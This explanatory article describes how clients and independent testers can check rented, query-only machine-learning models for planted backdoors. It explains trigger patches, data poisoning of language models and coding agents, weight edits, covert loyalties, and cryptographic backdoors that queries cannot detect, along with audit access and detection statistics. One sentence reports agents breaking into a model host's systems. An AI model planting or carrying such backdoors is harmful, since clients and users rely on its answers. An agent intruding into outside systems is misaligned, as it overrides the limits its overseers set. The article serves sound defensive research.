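# Testing hosted machine-learning models for hidden backdoors before use

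## Hosted models and hidden trained-in behaviour

A hosted machine-learning model runs on its provider's computers, and clients use it over the internet. Many organisations rent models this way because they lack the data, hardware or expertise to train their own. The client sends inputs and receives answers but has no direct access to the model. This leaves room for a backdoor, or trojan, which is hidden behaviour that ordinary quality checks miss. Somebody may have trained the model to behave well almost all the time but misbehave on a few chosen inputs. A client can ask an independent tester to check for a backdoor before relying on the service, but the tester, too, can usually only send inputs and read the answers.

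Suppose a company that builds driver-assistance software rents a traffic-sign classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, here "stop", "speed limit" and "warning". The company's software sends a photograph and the service returns a class; each such exchange is a query. A soft-label service also returns a score for every class, such as 0.95 for "stop" and 0.03 for "speed limit". *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) assumes a soft-label service. A hard-label service returns only the class. *AEVA* (2021), also on detection, addresses this harder case, with a tester who has only 40 ordinary images per class.

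The client sees neither the training data nor the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine every later answer. Dong and colleagues point out that governments, hospitals and banks buy face recognition, medical image analysis and risk assessment on these terms, because vendors protect their intellectual property. Such a client has only query access, which means it can send inputs and read outputs.

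### A stop sign with a sticker

The worry about outsourced training goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In the paper's scenario, a user sends a trainer the design of a neural network along with training data, and gets finished weights back. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so she accepts the network only if its accuracy on examples she held back reaches a threshold. A dishonest trainer therefore tries to produce a network that passes this check but gives wrong answers on inputs with some secret property.

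Gu and colleagues built such a network from 8,612 images of US traffic signs. The secret property was a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, near the bottom of the sign. A network trained without the backdoor classified 90.0% of ordinary test images correctly, and the backdoored one 89.3%. When a stop sign carried the yellow square, the backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time. Replacing the square with a picture of a bomb or a flower raised that rate to 94.2% and 93.7% respectively. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

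The yellow square is the trigger, the input feature that switches the backdoor on. "Speed limit" is the target class, the answer the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly (89.3% here). The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class (90.3%). An attacker wants both rates to be high.

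For a patch like this one, Dong and colleagues give the standard description of a triggered input:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·t

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and x' is the image after the attacker has added the trigger. The mask m is a list of the same length, with a 1 at every pixel the trigger covers and a 0 elsewhere. The pattern t holds the trigger's pixel values. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel, so the trigger's pixels replace the original ones where m is 1 and the rest stay unchanged. The attacker uses the same m and t for every image, which is why one sticker works on any stop sign.

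Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, write the attack success rate in the same notation. If f is the model, D a set of labelled images and φ(y) the class that the attacker wants for an image whose true class is y, then

attack success rate = (number of images in D for which f(x') = φ(y)) ÷ (number of images in D)

In the simplest attack, φ(y) is the same class for every image. Other attacks shift each class to a different wrong one, or change only one class. Popovic and colleagues note that most attacks need a success rate above 95%, and that some papers exclude images already in the target class when calculating this rate, which changes it slightly.

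### Where a backdoor comes from

The provider may be dishonest. Because it controls the training, it can plant any behaviour it likes, and it may do so for money. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical provider that trains a bank's loan classifier and then sells guaranteed approvals.

Even an honest provider can pass on a backdoor without knowing it. Large models learn from text and images that anyone can publish, so an attacker can publish material meant to end up in a training set, a technique called data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish two stages at which this can happen. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, draws on public data, so an outsider can attempt it but can't control whether the poisoned material survives the developer's filters. Post-training, which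 turns the raw model into a usable product, draws mostly on private data, so an attacker usually needs an insider at the company, who can study the filters first.

A backdoor may also come from a model that the provider built on. Few providers train everything from scratch, and many adapt a model that someone else has published. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored US network, with clean data, to recognise Swedish signs. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network adapted from a model without the backdoor. The backdoor had survived retraining in weakened form, yet the backdoored network was slightly more accurate than the comparison network on clean images. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker with access to a provider's systems can also replace the finished weights with a poisoned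 set. *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), lists both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as ways to make coding agents run malicious code.

The client sees the same interface in all of these cases, but the provider's assurances are more reliable in some than in others. If a supplier has deceived the provider, even a sincere assurance is very weak evidence that the model is safe. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a research programme run for the US intelligence agencies, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it builds on.

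### How practical the attack is

The number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model appears to stay roughly constant as the model and its training text grow. Size may therefore not protect the largest models, as it would if an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and tried to make each produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred documents were not enough. This result alone does not show that a harmful backdoor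 would reach a finished product, because producing gibberish does little harm and, in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, come much closer to showing that. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training text of several models, then used a clean post-training process to turn each into an agent, a model that runs commands on a user's computer. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing the more effective of two kinds of trigger, and on 10.5% of prompts containing the other. With the more effective trigger, the rate rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model. On a standard set of ordinary prompts, the poisoned models issued the command in 0.0% of samples. The average benchmark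 score after pre-training was 58.5%, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

One tenth of a per cent of 100 billion tokens (word fragments) is about 100 million, which is still a lot of text for an outsider to plant. But some attacks succeeded at 0.0005 per cent, or about half a million tokens. That is close to the roughly 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

An attacker with access to a finished model's weights can add a backdoor without poisoned training text. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues made a tiny edit to the weights of an 8-billion-weight agent without retraining it. The edited agent issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs and in none of the ordinary ones. The attack worked less well on a larger model, succeeding in 83.7% of triggered runs in the better of two attempts. An automated inspection of the weights caught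 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. This is encouraging for anyone who holds the weights, but a client with only query access cannot run the inspection. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft, where the work was done, has not seen attackers use the technique. These findings are evidence that backdoors are feasible, but they do not measure how many rented models contain one.

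### Triggers that are not stickers

The patched-input formula covers the oldest and most studied kind of trigger, but it does not fit even all image triggers. Colour filters and slight warping of the whole picture, for example, have no patch for a mask to mark out.

A semantic backdoor is triggered by a natural kind of scene or object, so the attacker adds nothing to the input. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from earlier work: cars with racing stripes, green cars, and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. Landmarks, vegetation or styles of clothing could also serve as triggers. The rented sign classifier, for example, might label every photograph of one particular bridge "speed limit". The attacker has good reason to pick scenes unlike anything in the client's own data, since an overlap would lower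 clean accuracy and reveal the backdoor. Berta and colleagues regard the maker of the model as the likely culprit, because pictures so unrelated to the task are unlikely to end up in the training set by accident.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment with text, the stronger trigger was an ordinary-looking folder path containing a company's name. The victim's own request supplies such a path, so the attacker need not be present, whereas someone has to put the sticker on the stop sign.

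With a covert loyalty, which most writers call a secret loyalty, even the misbehaviour is no longer fixed. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, define it as a disposition to covertly advance the interests of a particular principal (a politician, a company, a state) while the model appears to operate normally. They place it on a spectrum. At one end, a fixed trigger produces a fixed output. Further along, a wider range of circumstances triggers the behaviour and the output varies with the situation. The small models they trained for their experiments sit in between. The attack success rate becomes harder to measure as the behaviour becomes more varied, because somebody has to judge whether an answer served the principal. A plain political slant is easier to detect. Banerjee and Aarne observe that it shows up across the board, so an evaluator can find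 it by asking about sensitive topics often enough.

### What does not count as a backdoor

Every classifier makes mistakes, and most are unintentional. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the sign classifier without a backdoor was wrong on one image in ten. Such errors occur about as often in testing as in use, so a client can measure them and decide whether they are acceptable. The distinction between ordinary errors and backdoors is less clear when a model has learned a false shortcut from its data, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues call the resulting weaknesses "natural trojans" and warn that an attacker could exploit them just like planted ones. A tester with query access can observe a model's behaviour but not the intent behind it. Popovic and colleagues therefore treat any pattern with a high attack success rate as a backdoor vulnerability, whether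 deliberate or accidental. That seems the right policy for a client deciding whether to rely on the service, but it would be a poor basis for accusing the provider of wrongdoing.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. They can work on a model that nobody has tampered with, because they exploit weaknesses left by training. A backdoor is a weakness that the attacker creates, so the attacker can choose a trigger that looks innocent or is easy to apply. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a backdoored input can also count as an adversarial example for the backdoored model. But Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples are prevented, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of their inputs and respond to them.

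Malicious code in a model file is a more familiar security problem than a trained-in backdoor. Some file formats can carry instructions that run when a computer loads the model, and scanners of public model repositories look for them. A trained-in backdoor consists of ordinary weights, so it contains no suspicious instruction to flag. Users of a hosted model also can't scan the file, because it stays with the provider.

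### Why an accuracy test misses it

Suppose the client tests the service with inputs drawn at random, and each has probability p of containing the trigger. One query misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, and q independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − p)^q. The chance that at least one of them fires the backdoor is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^q

If p is one in a million and q is 100,000, the chance is about 9.5%. The client would need about three million queries to raise it to 95%.

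One in a million is also too high an estimate for many triggers. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues put the trigger in a corner that was dark in every clean image, so p was zero for any test drawn from that collection. Testing with random noise helps little. If a trigger consists of four grey pixels in fixed positions, each with 256 possible values, a noise image matches it exactly about once in 4.3 billion tries. Many models will respond to a near match, which improves the odds, but a client cannot count on that. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a phrase that only resembled the trigger mostly did not activate the backdoor.

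Even if a test input triggers the backdoor, the client may not recognise it. A classifier with 89.3% accuracy returns about 10,700 wrong answers in 100,000 queries, and the one caused by the trigger looks like any other misread stop sign. The overall score doesn't reveal the backdoor either. A trigger that appears once in a million inputs can change measured accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points, while chance alone moves the score of a 10,000-image test by around 0.3 points. Poisoned training can also affect results on clean images, which caused the drop from 90.0% to 89.3%, but a client has no cleanly trained version of the rented model to compare it with. Even that comparison might not have helped, because the network with the flower trigger scored 90.2%, slightly above the cleanly trained one.

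The calculation assumes that the client draws inputs blindly. A client who uses earlier answers to choose each new input can beat these odds if the answers change visibly as the inputs get closer to the trigger.

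## How the client, the tester and the service are arranged

Choosing each query based on earlier answers takes skill, computing power and practice on models with known backdoors. Few clients have all three, which is one reason to hire an independent tester.

### One test from start to finish

The company that rents the traffic-sign classifier first tells the tester what the service is for, which mistakes would do harm and how much risk it will accept. For example, reading a stop sign as a speed limit could kill someone, while reading a speed limit as a warning may only annoy the driver. The company also provides some ordinary photographs with correct labels. The sample can be small. In *Prompting the Unseen*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) give their tester between 1% and 10% of the usual test collection.

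Next comes the budget. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, expect an auditor to agree on a number of queries with the platform beforehand. A tester who signs up as an ordinary customer faces the provider's prices and rate limits instead. The tester can write out all its queries in advance or choose them adaptively, using a rule g that takes in everything seen so far:

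next query = g(x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here f(x) is the service's answer to the input x. When the budget runs out, the tester condenses the answers into a score. The tester raises an alarm if the score is at or above a threshold and passes the service otherwise. The score might be the attack success rate of the best trigger the tester could find, or a measure of how closely the service resembles reference models that the tester has trained, some clean and some with backdoors. The tester reports the result and the method's error rates, and the client decides whether to rent the service.

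Testing a hosted model before use is model-level detection, which checks whether the model has a backdoor. Input-level detection checks whether a particular input triggers a backdoor, and a client could run it as a filter during use. Huang and colleagues advise testing the model first because filters work badly on clean models. They measured two filters by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one (0.5 is guessing). The filters reached 0.81 and 0.79 on a model with a patch backdoor, but 0.45 and 0.51 on a clean model, where they would reject many harmless images.

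*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as a hypothesis test, which keeps a default belief unless the evidence against it is strong enough. If the default is that the service is clean, the tester has to prove otherwise and the provider gains by revealing as little as possible, whereas a default that the service is unsafe gives the provider a reason to volunteer evidence. A client who can walk away is free to presume the service unsafe, but queries alone will rarely overturn that presumption. Godinot and colleagues observe that proving the absence of misconduct through queries would require trying every possible input. A pass therefore means only that this method found nothing with the queries it used.

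### What each party knows and whom it must trust

The client knows its task and how much harm a failure would cause. It has to trust that the tester is competent and honest, and that the service it later uses is the one the tester examined.

The tester knows its method, the sample images and the answers it receives. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the tester does not know the kind of attack, the number of backdoors or the target class. The tester must also trust the service to treat its queries like anyone else's, although a dishonest provider may not.

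The provider has the weights and usually the training data, though it may not know about a backdoor that a supplier planted. It also sees every query as it arrives. An adaptive provider, meaning a dishonest one that knows the test method, can prepare for the test. Even an honest provider has to trust the tester with any information it reveals.

The tester should be independent of the provider. A provider that learns the queries in advance can correct its answers to them and leave the backdoor in place. If the provider pays the tester, the tester also has a reason to be lenient. Cen and Alur distinguish an external auditor, whom the audited organisation hires, from a third-party auditor, whom it does not hire. A tester working for the client is a third-party auditor in this sense.

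*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends further safeguards: disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between industry and audit jobs. These rules address bias, but an independent tester with a weak method can still miss a backdoor.

### The access ladder

How much the tester can do depends on what the provider lets it see.

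| Access | What the tester can do | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | Run test sets, try suspected triggers, search for inputs where the class flips | How close an input came to flipping |
| Soft labels | Follow small changes in the scores towards a trigger, compare score patterns with reference models | What happens inside the model |
| Weights | Calculate the effect of every pixel directly, inspect internal activity, retrain the model, scan for tampering | How the model came to be this way |
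| Training data and recipe | Look for poisoned examples, check how the developer built the model | Whether the served model really came from them |

Suppose part of the yellow square from Gu and colleagues' experiment raises the score for "speed limit" from 0.03 to 0.06. A soft-label service returns the scores, so the tester can see the increase and keep changing the pattern in that direction. A hard-label service returns "stop" both times, so the tester can't see the increase.

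With the weights, the tester can calculate the gradient, a list showing how strongly each pixel value affects a chosen score, in one pass through the network. With only soft labels, the tester has to estimate the gradient from queries. Changing one value at a time in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image takes 3,073 queries, one for each of the 3,072 values and one for the original, and a search needs many gradients. Other methods use fewer queries but give noisier estimates. For this reason, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes many query-only attacks as inefficient versions of attacks that use the weights.

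Some providers might share part of a model's internal activity but not its weights, which Casper and colleagues call grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term differently, to cover logs, hidden instructions to the model and records of an agent's actions. A business that deploys somebody else's model typically holds this material, so the client may be able to give the tester things that the provider would not. However, logs only cover inputs the model has already received.

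The bottom row of the table is better read as a different kind of access than as a higher level of the same kind. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can produce many models that behave differently, so a tester cannot determine from the data and training recipe how the served model behaves. Zeng and colleagues, for example, inserted a backdoor by editing the weights of a finished model, which leaves no trace in the training data. Inspecting the data could, however, reveal a poisoned example that no affordable number of queries would have found.

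### The dispute over access

Most outside testers can only query a model. Providers usually limit access to protect trade secrets and the privacy of people in the training data. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that even detailed output scores can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, and that supervising visitors takes up staff time. Casper and colleagues suspect that providers also want to avoid close inspection because it could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability.

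Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, and those guesses miss some failures, including backdoors. Testers can use queries to show that a fault exists, but they can't rule one out without further assumptions. They also can't see from queries how the service is put together. If a filter blocks a bad answer, for instance, they can't tell whether the model behind the filter is sound.

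Access to the weights addresses part of this. The tester can search with exact gradients, alter the model's internal activity directly to look for failures that are hard to provoke from outside, and study which internal features drive a decision. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that several of these techniques are immature, and warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it gives the public false confidence.

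In reply, Cen and Alur defend query access as the necessary minimum. Queries test the trained model itself, whereas data and design documents don't establish how it will behave. The same query test also works on models of different designs, costs relatively little and exposes few secrets. Cen and Alur don't claim that query access is always enough, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. They do go too far in saying that query results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, since that holds only if the provider returns the model's real answers.

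In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit, varying the access, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. In one task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned a classifier's answer to a different input from the one the auditor sent. An auditor that saw only labels had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level, however many queries it made. Seeing the raw score added 0.08 on average, and seeing internal layers added more.

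The results differed for the other two tasks. Extra queries mattered much more than access for measuring the gap between a classifier's average outputs for two groups of people. For spotting lies by large language models, the auditor reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes trade one resource for another, so a client whose provider refuses to share internal layers can ask for scores and a larger query budget instead.

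None of the three tasks was backdoor detection. The gap between groups shows up in ordinary answers, so collecting more of them improves the estimate. A well-hidden backdoor leaves little or no trace in ordinary answers, so finding one is more like the tasks where access mattered. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but deeper access does not guarantee success. With full access and the most data, the lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. A backdoor detector could similarly fail on an unfamiliar trigger.

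Casper and colleagues also propose ways for a provider to give testers access without releasing the model. The provider could run the testers' analyses on its own computers and return only the results, or admit testers to a secure room on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. They compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. A company selling a modest image classifier is unlikely to make such arrangements, but it could easily return scores as well as labels.

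### When the provider resells another company's model

So far the provider has run the model itself, but it may instead be an intermediary that claims to pass each query to a better-known supplier. Canim, Kundu and Payne (2019), in *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services*, ask how a client could check this claim. The intermediary they describe has a commercial motive to cheat, because it can charge for an expensive classifier while running a cheap one.

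If the client can also reach the supplier directly, it can send the same labelled images to the supplier and the intermediary. A clearly lower accuracy from the intermediary suggests fraud. For a stricter check, the supplier can publish its seed, the starting number that makes a training run repeatable. The client then sets up an identical copy with the supplier and compares individual answers, and a single mismatch exposes the intermediary. The supplier could also attach a certificate to every answer, or train its model to recognise a message hidden inside an image. The client would mix such images with ordinary ones, and a substitute model would fail to recognise the messages.

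These proposals come without experiments showing how well they work. They are also better suited to catching a lazy intermediary than a malicious one. The accuracy comparison would have missed Gu and colleagues' network with the flower trigger, which was no less accurate than the clean one. An intermediary could also forward nearly every query honestly and change the answer only when a trigger appears. A certificate that covers the answer should catch the change, but the other checks could catch it only if one of their queries contained the trigger.

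Language models are now commonly resold. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. They tested 24 model connections from three of these resellers, using prompts that bring out a model's characteristic style of answering, and 11 failed the identity check. Because the check is probabilistic, a failure is evidence of substitution but not proof, and it does not show that the reseller meant to deceive. Passing also does not show that the reseller will still provide the same model a week later. *KBF* (2026) describes a cheaper check that compares a reseller with the official service on factual questions at the edge of the model's knowledge.

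Even a perfect identity check would only show that the client is getting the supplier's model. If that model has a backdoor, an honest intermediary will pass the backdoor on to the client, so the tester still has to examine the model itself.

### How much an alarm means

Suppose that 1% of services have a backdoor. A detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the backdoored services, and it also flags 5% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 services, 100 have a backdoor and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean services. Of its 585 alarms, then, only 90 are right, or about 15%. In general, with π for the share of services that have a backdoor, s for the sensitivity and a for the false alarm rate,

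chance that an alarm is right = πs ÷ (πs + (1 − π)a)

The alarm raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 15%, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation. A second alarm, from a test with the same error rates, would raise it to about 77% if the two tests made their mistakes independently. Running the same method twice on the same service would not achieve this, since whatever caused a false alarm the first time would probably cause one again.

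Among the 9,415 services that pass, 10 have a backdoor, which is about 0.1%. This figure depends on the detector's 90% sensitivity, and researchers usually measure sensitivity on backdoors that they built themselves. If an adaptive provider's backdoors get past the detector 80% of the time, 80 of the 9,485 services that pass have one. The risk after a pass is then 0.84%, only slightly lower than before the test.

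Nobody knows π, the fraction of rented models that have backdoors. If it were 10%, two in three alarms would be correct, but at 0.1% fewer than one in fifty would be. A client can't interpret a result of "backdoor detected" alone, so the tester should at least report the detection rate s, the false-alarm rate a, and the kinds of backdoor used to measure them.

### Where to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more backdoors and rejects more clean services. The right setting depends on what each error costs the client. Let M be the expected loss from relying on a backdoored service and F the cost of turning down a clean one, such as the price of finding a replacement. If the client follows the detector's verdict, its average cost per service is

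π(1 − s)M + (1 − π)aF

Suppose that π is 1% and F is $20,000, and that the tester can choose between three thresholds.

| Threshold | Backdoors caught | False alarms | Average cost if M = $500,000 | Average cost if M = $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 1% | $1,698 | $15,198 |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | $1,490 | $5,990 |
| Low | 97% | 20% | $4,110 | $5,460 |

The medium threshold is best for the client with $500,000 at stake, and the low threshold is best for the client with $5 million at stake. Researchers often compare settings by Youden's J, which is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus one. J is highest for the medium threshold (0.85, against 0.69 and 0.77) whatever the stakes, because its formula includes neither the costs nor the base rate. That makes it a poor way to choose a setting for a particular client, though it is a reasonable way to compare detectors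 in a laboratory.

After the test, the client should reject the service if the probability of a backdoor exceeds F ÷ (F + M). With $5 million at stake, the cut-off is 0.4%, so the client should reject an untested service (1% probability) and accept one that passes at the medium threshold (0.1%). With only $50,000 at stake, the cut-off is 29%. The probability is lower than that even after an alarm, so the client might as well save the price of the test.

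### Who does the testing in late 2026

Legal requirements for independent testing have grown quickly, but they mostly concern the largest AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to make such developers hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the duty starts on 1 January 2028 at the earliest. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may impose confidentiality rules. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks, which differs considerably from searching for backdoors. Because the developer hires the auditor, the auditor is external in Cen and Alur's sense,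 not a third party.

California followed in September with two laws. CIO Dive reports that one sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. A New York State Assembly (2026) bill introduced on 29 July would bring in third-party verification of large developers and bar their affiliates from carrying it out. Members of Congress have also circulated a draft that would have the federal government license the auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026).

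The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues note that the code doesn't say what "appropriate" means in practice, and they believe query access with minimal information would meet its lowest standard.

Most testing of leading models is currently done under voluntary agreements. The testers include research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, the contracts are negotiated individually, their terms are rarely public, and they leave developers considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

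The terms of an outside investigation can be narrow. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance, Goyal and colleagues report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

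None of these measures appears to give an ordinary client the right to have a rented classifier tested. The company with the traffic-sign service has to negotiate that right or have its tester sign up as a normal customer and perhaps even commission a model, as a mystery shopper would. A negotiated contract can set the query budget, guarantee access to soft labels and protect the tester from legal action for probing the service. It should also require the provider to give notice when it changes the model, since Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

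## What proofs say about finding backdoors by query

A contract can set the query budget, but no affordable budget is large enough to find some backdoors. The hardest ones to find give no sign when a query comes close to a trigger. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) analyzes a model in which each possible input has a random chance ε of being a trigger, and the model behaves exactly like a clean one on every other input. The chance that m queries include a trigger is then at most mε, even if the tester uses all the earlier answers to choose each query. With ε at one in a million and 100,000 queries, the limit is 10%. Random sampling already reaches 9.5%, so choosing queries more skillfully can add only about half a percentage point.

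Randomly scattered triggers would be of little help to an attacker, however, because they would come up as rarely in deployment as in testing. The attacker needs inputs that no tester can find but that the attacker can produce at will. Cryptography provides this kind of asymmetry, since the holder of a secret key can easily do things that are impractical for everyone else.

### What "undetectable" means

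Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first formal definition of an undetectable backdoor. Their definition compares an honest training procedure, which takes training data and returns a classifier, with a dishonest one that returns both a classifier and a secret key. Anyone who has the key can change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can determine which procedure produced a given classifier.

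A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security and that can be thought of as the length of the key. For a tester with query access, the definition requires that

|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model)| is negligible

where "negligible" means smaller than 1/n, 1/n² and one over any other power of n, once n is large enough. The first probability is the test's true positive rate and the second its false positive rate. The difference between them is Youden's J, so against an undetectable backdoor every efficient test has a J of almost exactly zero.

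The detector in the earlier example flags 90% of backdoored services and 5% of clean ones. It would flag only 5% of services with an undetectable backdoor. If 1% of services had a backdoor and all of the backdoors were undetectable, a service would have a 1% chance of being backdoored whether it passed or was flagged. If half of the backdoors were undetectable, the detector would flag 47.5% of backdoored services, and a service that passed would have a 0.56% chance of being backdoored, compared with 0.1% in the original example.

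### A check that only the key holder can pass

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a dishonest counterpart that plants a backdoor undetectable by query. A one-way function is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. The usual candidate is multiplying two large prime numbers, because recovering the primes from their product seems very hard. Much of everyday cryptography, including digital signatures, also depends on one-way functions existing. A digital signature is a string of bits that someone with a secret key attaches to a message. Others can check that it is valid but cannot produce a valid one themselves.

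The backdoored service contains a hidden signature check. If an input carries a valid signature, the service gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it passes the input to an ordinary classifier and returns the result. In the loan example, a paying customer would learn how to adjust a few details of the application so that they form a signature.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an efficient tester could distinguish the backdoored service from the original by sending queries. The two services give identical answers to every input without a valid signature, so the tester must have sent an input with one. The tester doesn't have the secret key, so it must have forged the signature, which a secure signature scheme makes impractical. This argument doesn't depend on how the tester chooses its queries, so it also covers testing methods that haven't been invented yet.

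The tester can't expect to find the backdoor by chance either. Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler check, in which the secret is a random string of n bits and any given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. They suggest n = 2,048, which makes the probability about one in 3 × 10⁶¹⁶. A tester who had sent a billion queries a second since the universe began would have had roughly one chance in 10⁵⁹⁰ of passing the check even once.

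The signature version is also what Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicable, meaning that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one. But a client can resend an old one. If a bank keeps a record of a loan approval that makes no sense, resubmitting the same application should produce the same answer, which at least gives investigators some evidence after the harm is done.

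This attack is easiest on a hosted service, where the provider can run the signature check outside the neural network. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers by running a signature check alongside the network, and used the same mechanism for benign purposes such as proving who owns a model. Anyone who could read the provider's code might notice such a check, as Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge for their own version, but a client with query access sees only the model's answers.

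The backdoor works only if the input is long enough to hold the secret pattern and the attacker controls its exact content. These conditions are easy to meet with a loan application or an uploaded document. They are harder to meet with a road sign, because a camera photographs it from a different angle and in different light each time, so a sticker could hardly deliver a precise string of bits. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would make the trigger less fragile. Even so, the theorem is a more immediate worry for a bank than for the company with the traffic-sign classifier.

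### How much a wrong guess reveals

Whether a tester can find a trigger depends on how much each failed query reveals, and a huge number of possible triggers is not enough to defeat the tester. Hwang and Seok (2026) prove this in *What Response Marginals Miss* for a tester who has a complete list of H possible backdoored models and must find a trigger that works on the one being tested. Each query returns a class label, and the tester can compute without limit between queries.

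The proof uses two families of models that look equally hard. In both, each model has exactly one working trigger, and each query draws the same mix of labels from the family as a whole. In the FAST family, a wrong label can split the remaining possibilities roughly in half. In the SLOW family, each answer may eliminate only one possibility.

| Possible models | FAST | SLOW | Either family, if the tester learns only whether the trigger worked |
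|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,572,864 | 20 | 524,287 | 1,572,863 |

Hwang and Seok confirmed the predicted FAST and SLOW budgets with trained image classifiers for families of up to 48 models. The last row follows from their formulas.

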